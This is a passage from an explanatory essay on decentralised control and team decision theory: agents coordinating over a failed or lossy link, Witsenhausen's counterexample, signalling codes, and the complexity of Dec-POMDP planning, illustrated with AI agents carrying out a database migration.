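| 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.67 |

Suppose the copying agent's forecast puts the rush at 8 a.m. Its best estimate is 7 a.m., but with *c* = 2 it should pause at 6:30. It gives up some accuracy because the repointing agent can't see its forecast and will probably pause closer to 6 a.m.

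### What the link is worth

The value of communication is the best expected cost without it minus the best expected cost with it. For *c* = 2 this is 1.5 − 0.67, or about 0.83. If one unit of cost is $100, the link is worth about $83 on a night when the agents need it, and a backup link that they need one night in 50 is worth up to about $1.67 a night. The value rises with *c*, from 0.33 when pausing together doesn't matter to 1.13 when *c* = 8.

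A one-way link can still be valuable. Suppose the copying agent's forecast reaches the repointing agent but nothing comes back. Under the best plan, found by the same method, the copying agent pauses at its own best estimate, *y*₁/2, and the repointing agent, which can predict this exactly, does all the adjusting. For *c* = 2 the expected cost is 0.94, so the one-way link provides two thirds of the value of the full link.

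The copying agent can use that plan only if it knows its messages are arriving. If it hears nothing, assumes the link is dead in both directions, and multiplies its forecast by 1/4, the loss is at least 1.15. This is another reason to test each direction of a link separately.

The weight *c* also has no effect on what the agents do while the link is up. Both pause at (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/3 whether *c* is 0 or 8. Afshari and Mahajan (2018) note the general reason in *Team Optimal Decentralized State Estimation*: when all the information is in one place, the best estimate doesn't depend on how the cost weights the different errors. A company could therefore run its agents for months with *c* badly wrong, or without having considered it, and see no difference until the link failed.

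### A lost-link rule has to come from a joint plan

The multiplier of 1/4 is right only if the other agent uses it too. If the repointing agent acts on its own best estimate and multiplies by 1/2, the copying agent does best to multiply by 1/3, and the cost is 1.83. An agent that chooses its behaviour after the link fails has to guess which multiplier the other agent will use.

Before the night begins, the company can set both agents' multipliers to 1/2 and have the agents take turns choosing the best reply to each other. The multipliers then run 1/3, 5/18, 7/27 and so on towards 1/4. Yüksel and Saldi note that this turn-taking may lead to the team optimum when the problem is convex. With the go-or-stop table, it can get stuck at "both stop", so someone has to compare the two plans directly. Malikopoulos describes the most thorough version of such planning, the designer's approach, in which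 a designer derives everyone's strategy before the team starts, without seeing any of the data.

Capable agents could sometimes do this planning separately after the link fails, but it is much safer for the company to write the rule down beforehand. In the morning-rush example, if both agents know the variances, the value of *c*, and that the link is down, each can derive 1/4 without a message because there is only one optimum. The go-or-stop table also has a single best plan. But many jobs have ties. If the team could finish billing equally well on the old database or the new one, both agents could calculate perfectly and still choose differently. Even without a tie, the agents need the same figures, which they must get before the link fails. One agent may also take silence to mean a dead link while the other takes it to mean a slow one.

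It is a strong assumption that the agents know the probabilities. If the two agents hold different beliefs about how reliable their forecasts are, they no longer have a single expected cost to minimise, even though they want the same thing. Basar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, looked for equilibria between pairs of decision makers in this position, as one would in a game. If the agents have one owner, the remedy is fairly easy, because the owner can give both the same model. Even if that model is wrong, they will at least choose policies that fit together.

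The shared objective can also fail less visibly. Suppose the company scores each agent on its own timing error plus half of the charge for pausing apart. The two scores add up to the team's cost, but each agent now ignores the half of the charge that falls on the other. With *c* = 2, both settle on a multiplier of 1/3 and the team's cost rises from 1.5 to 1.56. The increase is small here, but the agents are now playing a game in which they have different objectives. A plan that is optimal for the team can still give such agents a reason to depart from it, so the company has to score every agent on the full team cost as well as write the plan down.

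### How far to move from the shared default

As *c* rises, the best multiplier falls from 1/2 towards 0. The more it matters that the agents act together, the closer each should stay to the default they both know. Adding agents also lowers the multiplier. If ten agents each had their own forecast and the *c* = 2 penalty applied to every pair whose pauses differed, the multiplier would be 1/20.

Keeping strictly to the default also becomes a better approximation to the best plan. At *c* = 8 its loss is 2.0, compared with 1.8 for the best plan, and that difference might not justify a more complicated rule. Acting on separate estimates gives a loss of 5.0. At *c* = 1, however, separate estimates do better than the default, with a loss of 1.5 compared with 2.0. So even in this simple example, freezing is not always the cautious choice when a link goes down.

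All of this assumes that the default is good. Suppose the migration falls on a public holiday, when the rush starts at 8 a.m. on average, and nobody has updated the agents. With *c* = 2, the loss is 10 for keeping to 6 a.m., 6 for using the multiplier of 1/4 that is optimal under a good default, and 4 for acting on separate estimates. Acting on separate estimates is the best of the three once the default is off by more than about 54 minutes.

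Mistakes about the forecasts have the opposite effect. If the typical forecast error is two hours, not one, the multiplier of 1/4 gives a loss of about 2.6 and separate estimates give 6.5, while the default still gives 2.0. An agent that doubts its own observations should stay nearer the default, and one with good reason to doubt the default should move further from it. If only one agent has that reason, though, acting on it will make the two agents' choices differ, which adds a large loss when *c* is large. The company should therefore check the default shortly before each job starts, while it can still reach every agent.

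Some tasks don't reward agreement. If a customer record has gone missing and only one agent needs to find it, two agents that search the same place waste half their effort. *List Estimation* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which several agents estimate the same quantity and only the closest answer counts. Two agents with slightly worse individual estimates can do better as a pair if their answers are more spread out, because they are less likely to both be far from the truth. For such a task, the company should give the agents different places to start, so that they don't duplicate each other's work even if they never regain contact.

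## When one agent's action changes what another sees

In the morning-rush problem, neither agent's pause time changed the traffic the other could see. During most of the migration, however, the repointing agent works from what the copying agent has written to the new database. If the link between them fails, that database is the repointing agent's only evidence of what the copying agent has been doing.

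### Who knows what the earlier agent knew

In a classical information structure, each agent knows everything the agents acting before it knew. *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Rotkowitz, 2006) describes the version with one controller, which can use information from every earlier step as well as the current one. The migration has this structure if the copying agent sends the repointing agent a full log of what it read and did, and the repointing agent sends that log and its own to the checking agent.

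A partially nested structure requires less, because an agent has to know what an earlier agent knew only if the earlier agent's actions affect what the later agent sees. Suppose the checking agent spends the first hour auditing old backups, which the other two agents never touch. It doesn't need their logs for this. The structure is still partially nested as long as the repointing agent, which works from the copying agent's results, gets the copying agent's log.

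In a nonclassical information structure, an agent's action affects what a later agent observes, and the later agent doesn't know what the earlier one knew. For example, the repointing agent might find that 300 billing records are missing from the new database. The copying agent may not have reached them yet, may have rejected them as duplicates, or may have started a rollback. The repointing agent could find out which from the copying agent's log, but the link that carries the log is down.

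So a cut link can turn a classical structure into a nonclassical one, but only because the agents share an environment. If the repointing agent couldn't see the new database either, neither agent's actions would affect the other's view, and they would be a static team again. A single agent can also have this problem. In a standard model that Saldi presents, every action is treated as the work of a separate agent, so a copying agent that restarts without its notes is like a new agent that sees its predecessor's results but doesn't know the reasons for them.

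Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules remain the best under a partially nested structure for teams with normally distributed uncertainty, quadratic costs and actions that simply add to the state. Roughly speaking, a later agent in such a structure knows what the earlier one knew, so it can work out what the earlier one did and subtract the effect. The earlier agent then has no reason to use its actions to pass on information.

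### Witsenhausen's problem

Hans Witsenhausen showed in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) that this result fails under a nonclassical structure, even with only two agents that each act once. His problem is abstract, but it could describe a small job in the migration.

Suppose the new database runs on two servers, and one has more load than the other. The imbalance *x*₀ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The copying agent knows *x*₀ exactly and can change it by *u*₁ by moving records, which leaves an imbalance of *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁. The repointing agent sees only a noisy reading, *x*₁ + *v*, where the noise *v* is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. It then corrects the imbalance by *u*₂, at no charge, by routing traffic differently. The team pays for moving records and for whatever imbalance is left:

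*k*²*u*₁² + (*x*₁ − *u*₂)²

Researchers usually test their methods on *k* = 0.2 and *s* = 5. The imbalance is then typically five times as large as the noise, and moving records carries a small penalty.

If the link worked, the copying agent would send *x*₀ and move nothing, and the repointing agent would cancel the imbalance exactly, so the cost would be zero. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) confirms this result for chains of any length in which each agent inherits the earlier agents' observations.

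Now cut the link. If the copying agent does nothing, the repointing agent's best estimate of the imbalance is 25/26 of its reading, and the average squared error is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the copying agent removes the whole imbalance itself, moving records costs 0.04 × 25 = 1. A linear rule removes some fixed fraction *a* of the imbalance, and since *k*²*s*² = 1, its expected cost is:

J(*a*) = *a*² + 25(1 − *a*)² / (25(1 − *a*)² + 1)

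Zhu and Başar show that this function has two minima, at *a* ≈ 0.042 and *a* ≈ 0.958, both with a value of exactly 0.96. The best linear rule therefore improves on doing nothing by less than 0.2%.

Witsenhausen's alternative was to push every positive imbalance to +5 and every negative one to −5. The copying agent then moves the imbalance by the difference between 5 and |*x*₀|. The average of |*x*₀| is *s*√(2/π), or about 3.99, so:

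E[*u*₁²] = 25 − 10 × 3.99 + 25 ≈ 10.11

Multiplying by 0.04 gives a moving cost of 0.404. The repointing agent only has to decide whether the imbalance is +5 or −5. It errs only if the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million, so these errors add almost nothing. The total cost is about 0.404, less than half that of the best linear rule.

Suppose *x*₀ is 3. The copying agent moves it to 5, which makes the imbalance worse, but the repointing agent can then read it correctly and remove it completely. The action both controls the imbalance and signals its size. In *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder*, Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust (2025) use this signalling in a version with a long sequence of states. Their first agent shapes the states so that the second, which sees the whole sequence of noisy readings,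 can recover them with no estimation error.

### Better codes and a harder search

Zhu and Başar lower the cost to about 0.365 by setting the imbalance to around ±4 instead of ±5. Using more levels lowers the cost further, because the copying agent then rarely has to move the imbalance far. In 2001, Lee, Lau and Ho found a policy with seven levels, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, that has a cost of 0.167. With this policy, noise of a little over 3 is enough to make the repointing agent misread the level, which happens about once in a thousand readings, but these errors add much less to the cost than the smaller moves save.

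| What the copying agent does | Moving cost | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends *x*₀ over a working link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Removes about 4% (linear) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Removes about 96% (linear) | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Removes everything | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Pushes to +5 or −5 | 0.404 | Under 0.001 | 0.404 |
| Pushes to one of seven levels | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |

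By these figures, the link's value also depends on which policy the agents would use without it. If one unit of cost is $100, a company that considered only linear rules would value the link at $96 on a night when the agents need it. If the agents could use the seven-level policy instead, the link would be worth less than $17.

The seven-level policy is slightly better if each level slopes a little, and Lee and his co-authors used such slopes. Later searches, including one by Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014) in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, have made only tiny improvements, and the best costs remain close to 0.167. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems*, credits an earlier algorithm with the best-known results and extends it to other control problems.

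Small differences in the later decimals can come from sampling error. Telsang and colleagues tested the 2001 levels on 600,000 simulated cases and got a cost of 0.1669, which is 0.0004 lower than 0.1673. But the same simulation gave 0.9587 for the best linear rule, whose exact cost is 0.96, and that error of 0.0013 is larger than the apparent improvement.

The search is hard because the cost isn't convex. The repointing agent applies its rule to a reading that the copying agent has already changed, so averaging two good plans doesn't average their results. In one of the two best linear plans, the copying agent removes 4% of the imbalance and the repointing agent multiplies its reading by 0.96. In the other, the copying agent removes 96% and the repointing agent multiplies by 0.04. Both plans have a cost of 0.96. When the copying agent removes half the imbalance, the cost is at least 1.11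 however well the repointing agent responds. If the cost were convex, a plan halfway between the two would have a cost of no more than 0.96.

Radner's theorem therefore gives no guarantee here, and a plan that neither agent can improve alone may be far from the best. Telsang and colleagues derived the equations that such a plan must satisfy and solved an approximate version of them. Their solution scored 0.171, where lower is better, slightly worse than the 2001 policy.

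### Has anyone found the exact optimum?

Witsenhausen proved in 1968 that a best policy exists, and Saldi later proved it by a different method. But the exact optimum for *k* = 0.2 and *s* = 5 is still unknown, and Zhu and Başar wrote in November 2026 that nobody had a closed-form solution to the general problem.

The month before, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) had solved part of the problem by proving exactly when a linear policy is best. If *s* is at most 1/2, so that the noise is at least twice as large as the initial uncertainty, a linear policy is best whatever the penalty for moving records. For larger *s*, it is best only if *k* is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as *s* grows. Wherever a linear policy is best, there is only one optimal pair of policies. Lu and Li's formula gives a threshold of about 1.98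 for *s* = 5, so the usual test case, with *k* = 0.2, is far inside the region where nonlinear policies do better.

They proved that in that region the copying agent's best policy can't be "tame", a term from geometry for functions without endlessly repeating complications. Tame functions include every formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, and every staircase with finitely many steps, so the seven-level policy can't be exactly optimal. An evenly spaced staircase that goes on forever can't be optimal either, because the ratio of *x*₁ to *x*₀ would approach 1 as the imbalance grows, and under an optimal policy that ratio never settles.

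This result concerns the exact optimum and doesn't show that simple policies perform much worse. Lu and Li also searched numerically for nonlinear policies at 106 pairs of *k* and *s* inside the nonlinear region and beat the best linear policy at only 39. They note that such searches can miss gains that occur only at very rare values of *x*₀. That probably explains why Telsang and colleagues treat linear policies as optimal at *k* = 1 and *s* = 5, although Lu and Li's theorem shows they aren't. The difference in performance there may be too small to notice.

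*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) calculates a lower bound on the cost of any policy and shows that evenly spaced levels never cost more than eight times that bound, whatever the values of *k* and *s*. The unknown optimum must therefore cost at least an eighth as much as the levels. Linear rules have no such guarantee. With *k* = 0.01 and *s* = 500, the best linear rule costs about 1, while levels about 9.9 apart cost 0.00089, less than a thousandth as much.

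Rotkowitz objects to judging policies by average cost, the standard by which linear rules lose. Linear rules are optimal if policies are judged instead by the worst possible ratio of the size of the outcome to the size of the disturbances. Grover and colleagues reply that this standard makes the team give up performance to guard against impossible events, including noise that depends on the starting state in the most harmful way. Engineers usually know roughly how large the noise is, and even a bound on it is enough for a policy with levels to beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. For the migration, I'd side with Grover and colleagues, since the company can measure how far off its readings tend to be.

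Signalling doesn't always help in a nonclassical structure, though. Lu and Li cite a 1987 proof by Bansal and Başar that linear rules stay optimal in a family of similar problems if the cost contains no product of the two agents' actions. Witsenhausen's cost does contain one, since expanding (*x*₀ + *u*₁ − *u*₂)² gives a term in *u*₁*u*₂. The copying agent benefits when its peer can infer what it did, because the peer's right correction depends on that action.

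### When commands go unacknowledged

A controller that works alone can face a similar problem if it can't tell whether its commands arrive. In *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues (2007) studied a controller that sends commands to a machine and receives noisy sensor readings over a network that randomly loses messages in both directions.

If the controller receives the machine's acknowledgements, it knows which commands took effect. Engineers can then design estimation and control separately. One part of the system computes the best estimate of the machine's state, and the other acts on that estimate as if it were exact. The best control rule is linear in the estimate.

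Even with acknowledgements, errors can't be kept under control if the network loses too many messages. Suppose an uncorrected error grows by half at every step. Its square then grows by a factor of 2.25, so the average squared error stays bounded only if the network loses less than 1/2.25, or about 44%, of messages in each direction.

Schenato and colleagues showed that without acknowledgements, estimation and control can't be designed separately, and the best rule is in general nonlinear. Suppose the network delivers 90% of commands and the controller orders a shift of 10 units. The machine has moved by either 10 or 0, which adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 3 units. An order to shift by 1 unit adds only 0.3. But the larger shift is easier to detect, because a controller using a sensor with a typical error of 1 unit can easily distinguish a shift of 10 from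 no shift, but can't reliably do so for a shift of 1. The size of a command therefore affects both what the machine does and what the controller knows afterwards, just as the copying agent's action does in Witsenhausen's problem.

This difficulty goes away if every reading that arrives shows the machine's exact state. The best rule is then linear again, even without acknowledgements. An agent that gets no reply to "redirect billing" should therefore check where billing traffic is going before it chooses its next command.

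An agent can also use acknowledgements to tell when signalling is worthwhile. Suppose the copying agent sends *x*₀ over an unreliable link before it acts, and acknowledgements always get through. It can leave the imbalance alone if it receives an acknowledgement and push to ±5 if it doesn't. The repointing agent will know which it did, because the copying agent receives an acknowledgement exactly when the message arrives. If 1% of messages get lost, the expected cost is about 0.004. Without acknowledgements, the copying agent has to signal every time or never. Signalling every time has an expected cost of 0.404 even when the message arrives, so it is worthwhile only if the link loses more than about 42% of messages. At a 1% loss rate, the copying agent should never signal, and the expected cost is about 0.01.

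### Signals need a code

All these savings depend on the repointing agent knowing how to interpret the imbalance. The next table shows what happens if the link is down and the agents disagree about whether the copying agent is signalling.

| | Repointing agent expects no signal | Repointing agent expects +5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying agent leaves *x*₀ alone | 0.96 | 10.88 |
| Copying agent pushes to +5 or −5 | 1.37 | 0.40 |

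If the copying agent invents the code after the link fails, it incurs the penalty for moving the records, its peer learns nothing extra from the result, and the total penalty rises from 0.96 to 1.37. It is much worse for the repointing agent to wrongly assume there is a code, because it then adjusts an imbalance of 1 by 5, and the total penalty rises to 10.88. If the repointing agent has to choose between these two readings of the imbalance, it should assume a code only if it is more than 91% sure that the copying agent is using one.

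Agents that keep to linear plans can also choose mismatched ones, because the two best linear plans tie at a cost of 0.96. If the copying agent leaves 96% of the imbalance for its peer, and the repointing agent assumes that only 4% is left, the cost rises to about 21.

Small differences in the agents' figures can do similar damage. Zhu and Başar studied a chain of three agents, where the middle one has to read the first one's signal and pass on its own. Using linear rules for the first two agents, they found three very different plans that small adjustments can't improve. The first agent can remove nearly all of the imbalance, the first two can share the work, or both can leave it to the last. With *s* = 5, sharing has the lowest loss, at 0.90 compared with 0.96, but this holds only if *s* is between about 4.7 and 5.3. Below that range the first agent should do nearly everything, and above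 it the first two should do almost nothing. If the first agent believes that *s* is 5.4 and the others believe that it is 4.6, the first agent will leave the work to peers who assume that it is already done.

The company can avoid this by choosing a code before the night begins. In the migration, a natural code is for the copying agent to pause only after finishing a whole service. The new database then holds complete records for either three or four services, with none partly copied, and the repointing agent can tell which even if its count is a few hundred records out of date. Under this rule, the copying agent may have to spend another 20 minutes on support records when it would otherwise have paused at once. Like the push to ±5, this extra work makes the result easier to read.

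Agents can often signal in an easier way. Witsenhausen's first agent can communicate only by changing the imbalance, but the company could give the migration agents a status table in the new database. The copying agent would write "billing complete, 2:40" there, and the repointing agent could read the entry without the link. The agents need a rule for keeping the entry accurate, such as deleting it before a rollback starts.

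Agents should take similar care with a link that still partly works. Grover and colleagues discuss an example by Martins in which the first agent has a noisy side channel to the second. Linear rules waste this channel by sending the most significant digits of the state, which the second agent can already estimate from its own reading. If only a few short messages are getting through, the copying agent shouldn't use one to say "billing is nearly finished", which its peer can see in the database. Saying "the 300 missing records were duplicates" would be far more useful.

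The engineer needs to know the code too. In the example where *x*₀ was 3, an engineer who came back online at that moment and read the log would see an agent spending money to make an imbalance worse. The engineer might reasonably stop the agent or undo the change, and the repointing agent would then misread the result. If the company writes the code into the plan that the engineer approves, the engineer can tell a deliberate signal from a fault, and can also see when an agent is sending signals nobody agreed to.

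## Why the best plan usually cannot be computed, and what makes it easier

Witsenhausen's two agents act once each, and nobody has found their exact optimal plan. The migration agents make many decisions in a night, and each decision can change what both agents see later. The standard model for this kind of job is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means no agent sees the whole situation. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

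Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, build the model from these parts:

- a set of states, including a known starting state
- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability of moving from one state to another, given every agent's action
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations
- a single reward for the whole team at each step, with costs as negative rewards
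- a number of steps, called the horizon

Here a policy tells an agent what to do after every sequence of observations it might make, including missing messages.

### Counting the plans

Suppose two agents each choose four times whether to go on, hold or roll back, and each sees either "healthy" or "faulty" after every choice. Each agent's policy needs a decision for every sequence of observations the agent could have seen so far, so it needs one for the first step, two for the second, four for the third and eight for the fourth. That makes 15 decisions with three options each, so each agent has 3^15 possible policies, or about 14 million. The next table shows how long a computer would take to check every pair of policies at a billion pairs a second.

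| Steps | Decisions in each policy | Policies for each agent | Pairs of policies | Time to check every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 | Under a microsecond |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million | 5 milliseconds |
| 4 | 15 | 14 million | 2 × 10^14 | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 31 | 6 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^29 | 12 trillion years |

Each extra step more than squares the number of pairs. A computer a million times faster would still need 12 million years for five steps.

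A huge number of plans doesn't by itself make a problem hard, though. If the link always worked, the two agents could act as one, with nine joint actions and four joint observations. Over four steps, this combined agent would have about 10^81 policies, far more than the silent pair. But it could find the best policy with dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backwards. By its last decision, it has gone through one of about 47,000 sequences of actions and observations. It picks the best of nine actions for each sequence, then does the same for the earlier steps, which takes about 430,000 evaluations in total.

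The silent pair can't work out its decisions one at a time like this. The repointing agent's best action after seeing "healthy, faulty" depends on what the copying agent is about to do, which depends on observations only the copying agent has made. Each entry in one agent's policy therefore depends on many entries in the other's. Mahajan explains that a method for finding the team's best plan has to choose entire rules at each step, rather than single actions as in ordinary dynamic programming.

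### From P to NEXP

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem's description. A problem is in P if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. If the power is three, for example, doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. A problem is in PSPACE if the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, although the time may grow exponentially. A problem is in NEXP if a correct guess at the solution can be written down and checked in exponential time, although finding a solution may take far longer. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete" for that class.

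Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared three kinds of planning over a limited number of steps. Planning for one agent is P-complete if it sees the full state and PSPACE-complete if it has partial information. They proved that planning for two or more agents with different partial information is NEXP-complete. P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP. In the worst case, an exact solution probably takes doubly exponential time, the same rate at which the number of pairs grows in the table.

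Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a job for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles from a short list can cover a large square grid, when only certain tiles may sit next to each other and one particular tile must go in the top left corner. In the job, each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, if both agents have the same square and name different tiles, or if either agent breaks the corner rule.

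The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed on a complete, correct tiling beforehand. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has more than a million squares, but 40 coin tosses are enough to pick two of them at random, so a short task can require solving a very large tiling problem. If the agents could talk after seeing their squares, they could name two tiles that fit together without ever needing a complete tiling. If they can't talk, each agent's answer for every square has to fit the other's answer for every square.

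*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the absence of a common belief state. A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a belief, a probability for each possible state, and plan from that. Two agents with different observations hold different beliefs, and each must also allow for what the other might believe.

Much smaller problems are hard too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1986 that a version of Witsenhausen's problem with finitely many possible values is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein cite Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis for a related result, that a simple decision problem for two agents is NP-hard even if one agent has only two actions and the other has three.

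Even a nearly optimal plan is hard to compute in general. Goldman and Zilberstein report a 2003 proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that approximating the best plan remains in the NEXP range. Some problems are easier, such as Witsenhausen's, where a plan that uses evenly spaced levels has a guaranteed limit on how far it falls short of the best one.

### Do ordinary jobs resemble the worst case?

Hardness results concern the worst problems in a class, and a real database migration is unlikely to contain a tiling puzzle. Engineers solve many problems every day that are hard in theory. An ordinary job may have an obvious best plan, or a symmetry that rules out most of the candidate plans.

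The objection is right that NEXP-completeness can't show that any particular migration is hard to plan. But the proof relies on features that are common: two agents see different things, can't compare what they see, and lose if their actions clash. The table's count also applies to every job of that size, so a planner can avoid it only if the job has some special structure.

Even problems in the easy classes can be too hard to solve in practice. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) warn in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that a polynomial in the number of states may still be impractically large. If the company has 40 services, and each is on either the old database or the new one, the migration has about a trillion states, even without counting faults. It is therefore useful to know which features of a job make planning easier, and whether the company can give its own job those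 features.

### Passing on the earlier agent's information

Partial nesting is one such feature, because the later agent has the earlier one's information. Suppose the copying agent observes *y*₁ and shifts the load by *ay*₁, where *a* is a number fixed in advance. The repointing agent then observes:

*y*₂ = *x* + *ay*₁ + *n*

Here *x* is the original load and *n* is noise. If the repointing agent also knows *y*₁, it can subtract *ay*₁, which leaves *x* + *n*, a quantity that the copying agent's action doesn't affect. This makes the problem a static team problem. If it has normally distributed uncertainty and a quadratic cost, like the morning-rush problem, a planner only has to solve a set of linear equations. A laptop can solve hundreds of such equations in well under a second.

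The company can protect this structure by having the copying agent store its log with the records it writes. The repointing agent then gets the log whenever it gets the records, even if the direct link is down.

This works much less well for choices such as "go on" or "stop". The small problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved NP-hard is a static team, so a problem can be hard even when one agent's actions don't affect what the other observes. Gupta and colleagues say that dynamic programming handles classical information structures well, but that no systematic method works for every team outside that class.

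### Planning from what everybody knows

The common information method uses whatever the agents still share. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, divide each agent's information into a shared memory that every agent can read and a private remainder. The method then has five stages:

1. Imagine a coordinator who reads only the shared memory. The coordinator can't choose the agents' actions directly, because it doesn't know what they have seen privately. Instead it gives each agent a prescription, a rule such as "if your half looks healthy, go on, and otherwise stop".
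2. Treat the coordinator as a single decision maker with partial information. The hidden state includes the agents' private information, and the coordinator's "actions" are the prescriptions.
3. Work out the coordinator's belief about that hidden state, and use dynamic programming to find the best prescriptions for each belief.
4. Check that the real team can do equally well. Every agent can read the shared memory and so can work out which prescriptions the coordinator would give. No coordinator has to exist.
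5. Turn the result into a policy for each agent, which combines its private information with the belief that all of them can calculate.

In their smallest example, two agents both see one shared yes-or-no signal, each also sees a private one, and each then chooses between two actions. In the migration, the shared signal could be whether the old database is still accepting changes, and the private one could be whether the agent's own half looks healthy. Each agent can see four combinations of signals, so it has 16 possible policies, and the two agents together have 256 possible pairs of policies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared signal separately and compare 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, which makes 32 in total instead of 256.

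The reduction grows quickly with the amount of shared information. If the shared signal had ten possible values, there would be about a trillion pairs of policies but only 160 pairs of prescriptions.

This method needs the private part to stay small, so it depends on the link. If messages always arrive three steps late, each agent's private information covers only the last few steps, however long the job runs. If the link is dead, nothing new enters the shared memory. In the earlier example, the number of private histories each prescription must cover then doubles at every step. Even steady delays can be tricky. Malikopoulos recounts that Witsenhausen asserted a general form for the best policies under delayed sharing, and that Varaiya and Walrand later found an example in which policies of that form weren't optimal.

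### Meeting at fixed times

A company can limit the agents' private information by scheduling times for them to share everything they have seen and done. Nayyar and colleagues treat this periodic sharing as a special case of their method.

The two agents described earlier, each with three actions and two observations, have about 10^243 pairs of policies for an eight-step job if they never share information. Suppose instead that they pool their information after every second step and always learn from this which of ten situations the job is in. The planner can then start with the last two steps, find the best of 729 pairs of policies for each situation, and work backwards through the earlier two-step blocks. It has to check only 22,599 pairs in total. If the agents pooled their information only after the fourth step, it would have to check about 2 × 10^15.

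The calculation assumes that every exchange succeeds and that both agents know it. Over a bad link, the copying agent's log may arrive while the repointing agent's is lost, and then only one of them is ready to start the next block. So the plan needs a rule for missed exchanges, which brings back some of the complexity the schedule removed. A schedule is still useful over a link that usually works, because it limits how much the agents' information can differ between exchanges.

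### Separating the agents' work

Planning also gets easier if the agents can't affect each other's progress or observations. Goldman and Zilberstein show that if the agents' combined observations also always reveal the full state, each agent needs to remember only its own current state and the time. The planning problem then drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, even though the agents' shared reward still depends on what both of them do.

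In the four-step example, if such an agent's own part of the job is always in one of two states, it needs seven decisions instead of 15. The number of pairs then falls from 2 × 10^14 to 4.8 million. A fifth step multiplies that by 81, to about 390 million, which a computer could check in under half a second.

The problem can be easier still when the agents have one fixed goal. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots that have to meet on Mars but can't see or contact each other. If the lander is the only meeting place and every move incurs the same penalty, each robot should take its own best route there. Planning is then P-complete, because each robot's route is a separate single-agent problem.

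Having several possible meeting places makes planning harder only if a robot might do better by switching sites along the way. A robot that gets stuck on the way to the lander might do better to head for another site, but the other robot won't know it has switched. If switching never helps, a planner can work out the best routes to each site and pick the best site before the robots set out. In the migration, "finish the service you are on, then pause" has the same advantage as a single meeting place, because each agent can work towards that point without knowing how far the other has got.

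This simplicity has a drawback when the work does interact. If the company forbids the repointing agent from touching any service until morning, the agents can't get in each other's way, but the job takes longer. The company has to weigh that delay against the harm a poor joint plan could do.

### Deciding when to send a message

So far the link has simply worked or failed, but an agent on a slow or crowded link also has to decide which messages are worth sending. Pynadath and Tambe make this part of the plan. In their model, each agent has one policy for messages and another for actions, and at every step it first decides what to send and then what to do. The difficulty of finding the best pair of policies depends on what the agents can see and whether messages are free:

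| What the agents can see | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their combined observations reveal the full state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Their combined observations reveal only part of it | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody sees anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When communication is free, meaning that messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and intact, no policy beats telling everyone everything, so the planner doesn't have to decide what to communicate. Any penalty for sending messages makes planning hard again, because the planner must also consider plans in which the agents stay silent. A degraded channel can't provide instant and perfect delivery, so communication over it isn't free in this sense. The last row shows why a design shouldn't be judged by how easy it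 is to plan for, since switching off every sensor makes planning easier but the results worse.

Practical systems use simpler tests. STEAM, a program for coordinating teams of agents, uses one to decide whether an agent should announce that a shared goal has been reached. The agent multiplies the probability that its teammates would otherwise fail to stop together by the cost of that failure, and sends the message if the result is more than the cost of the message. If the probability is 20%, the failure costs $50 and the message costs $1, the expected saving is $10, so the agent should send it. If the link delivers only 5% of messages, the expected saving falls to 50 cents, so the agent should not. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a significant range of settings. Their own test compares everything that could follow from sending or not sending, which gives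 better decisions but takes exponential time.

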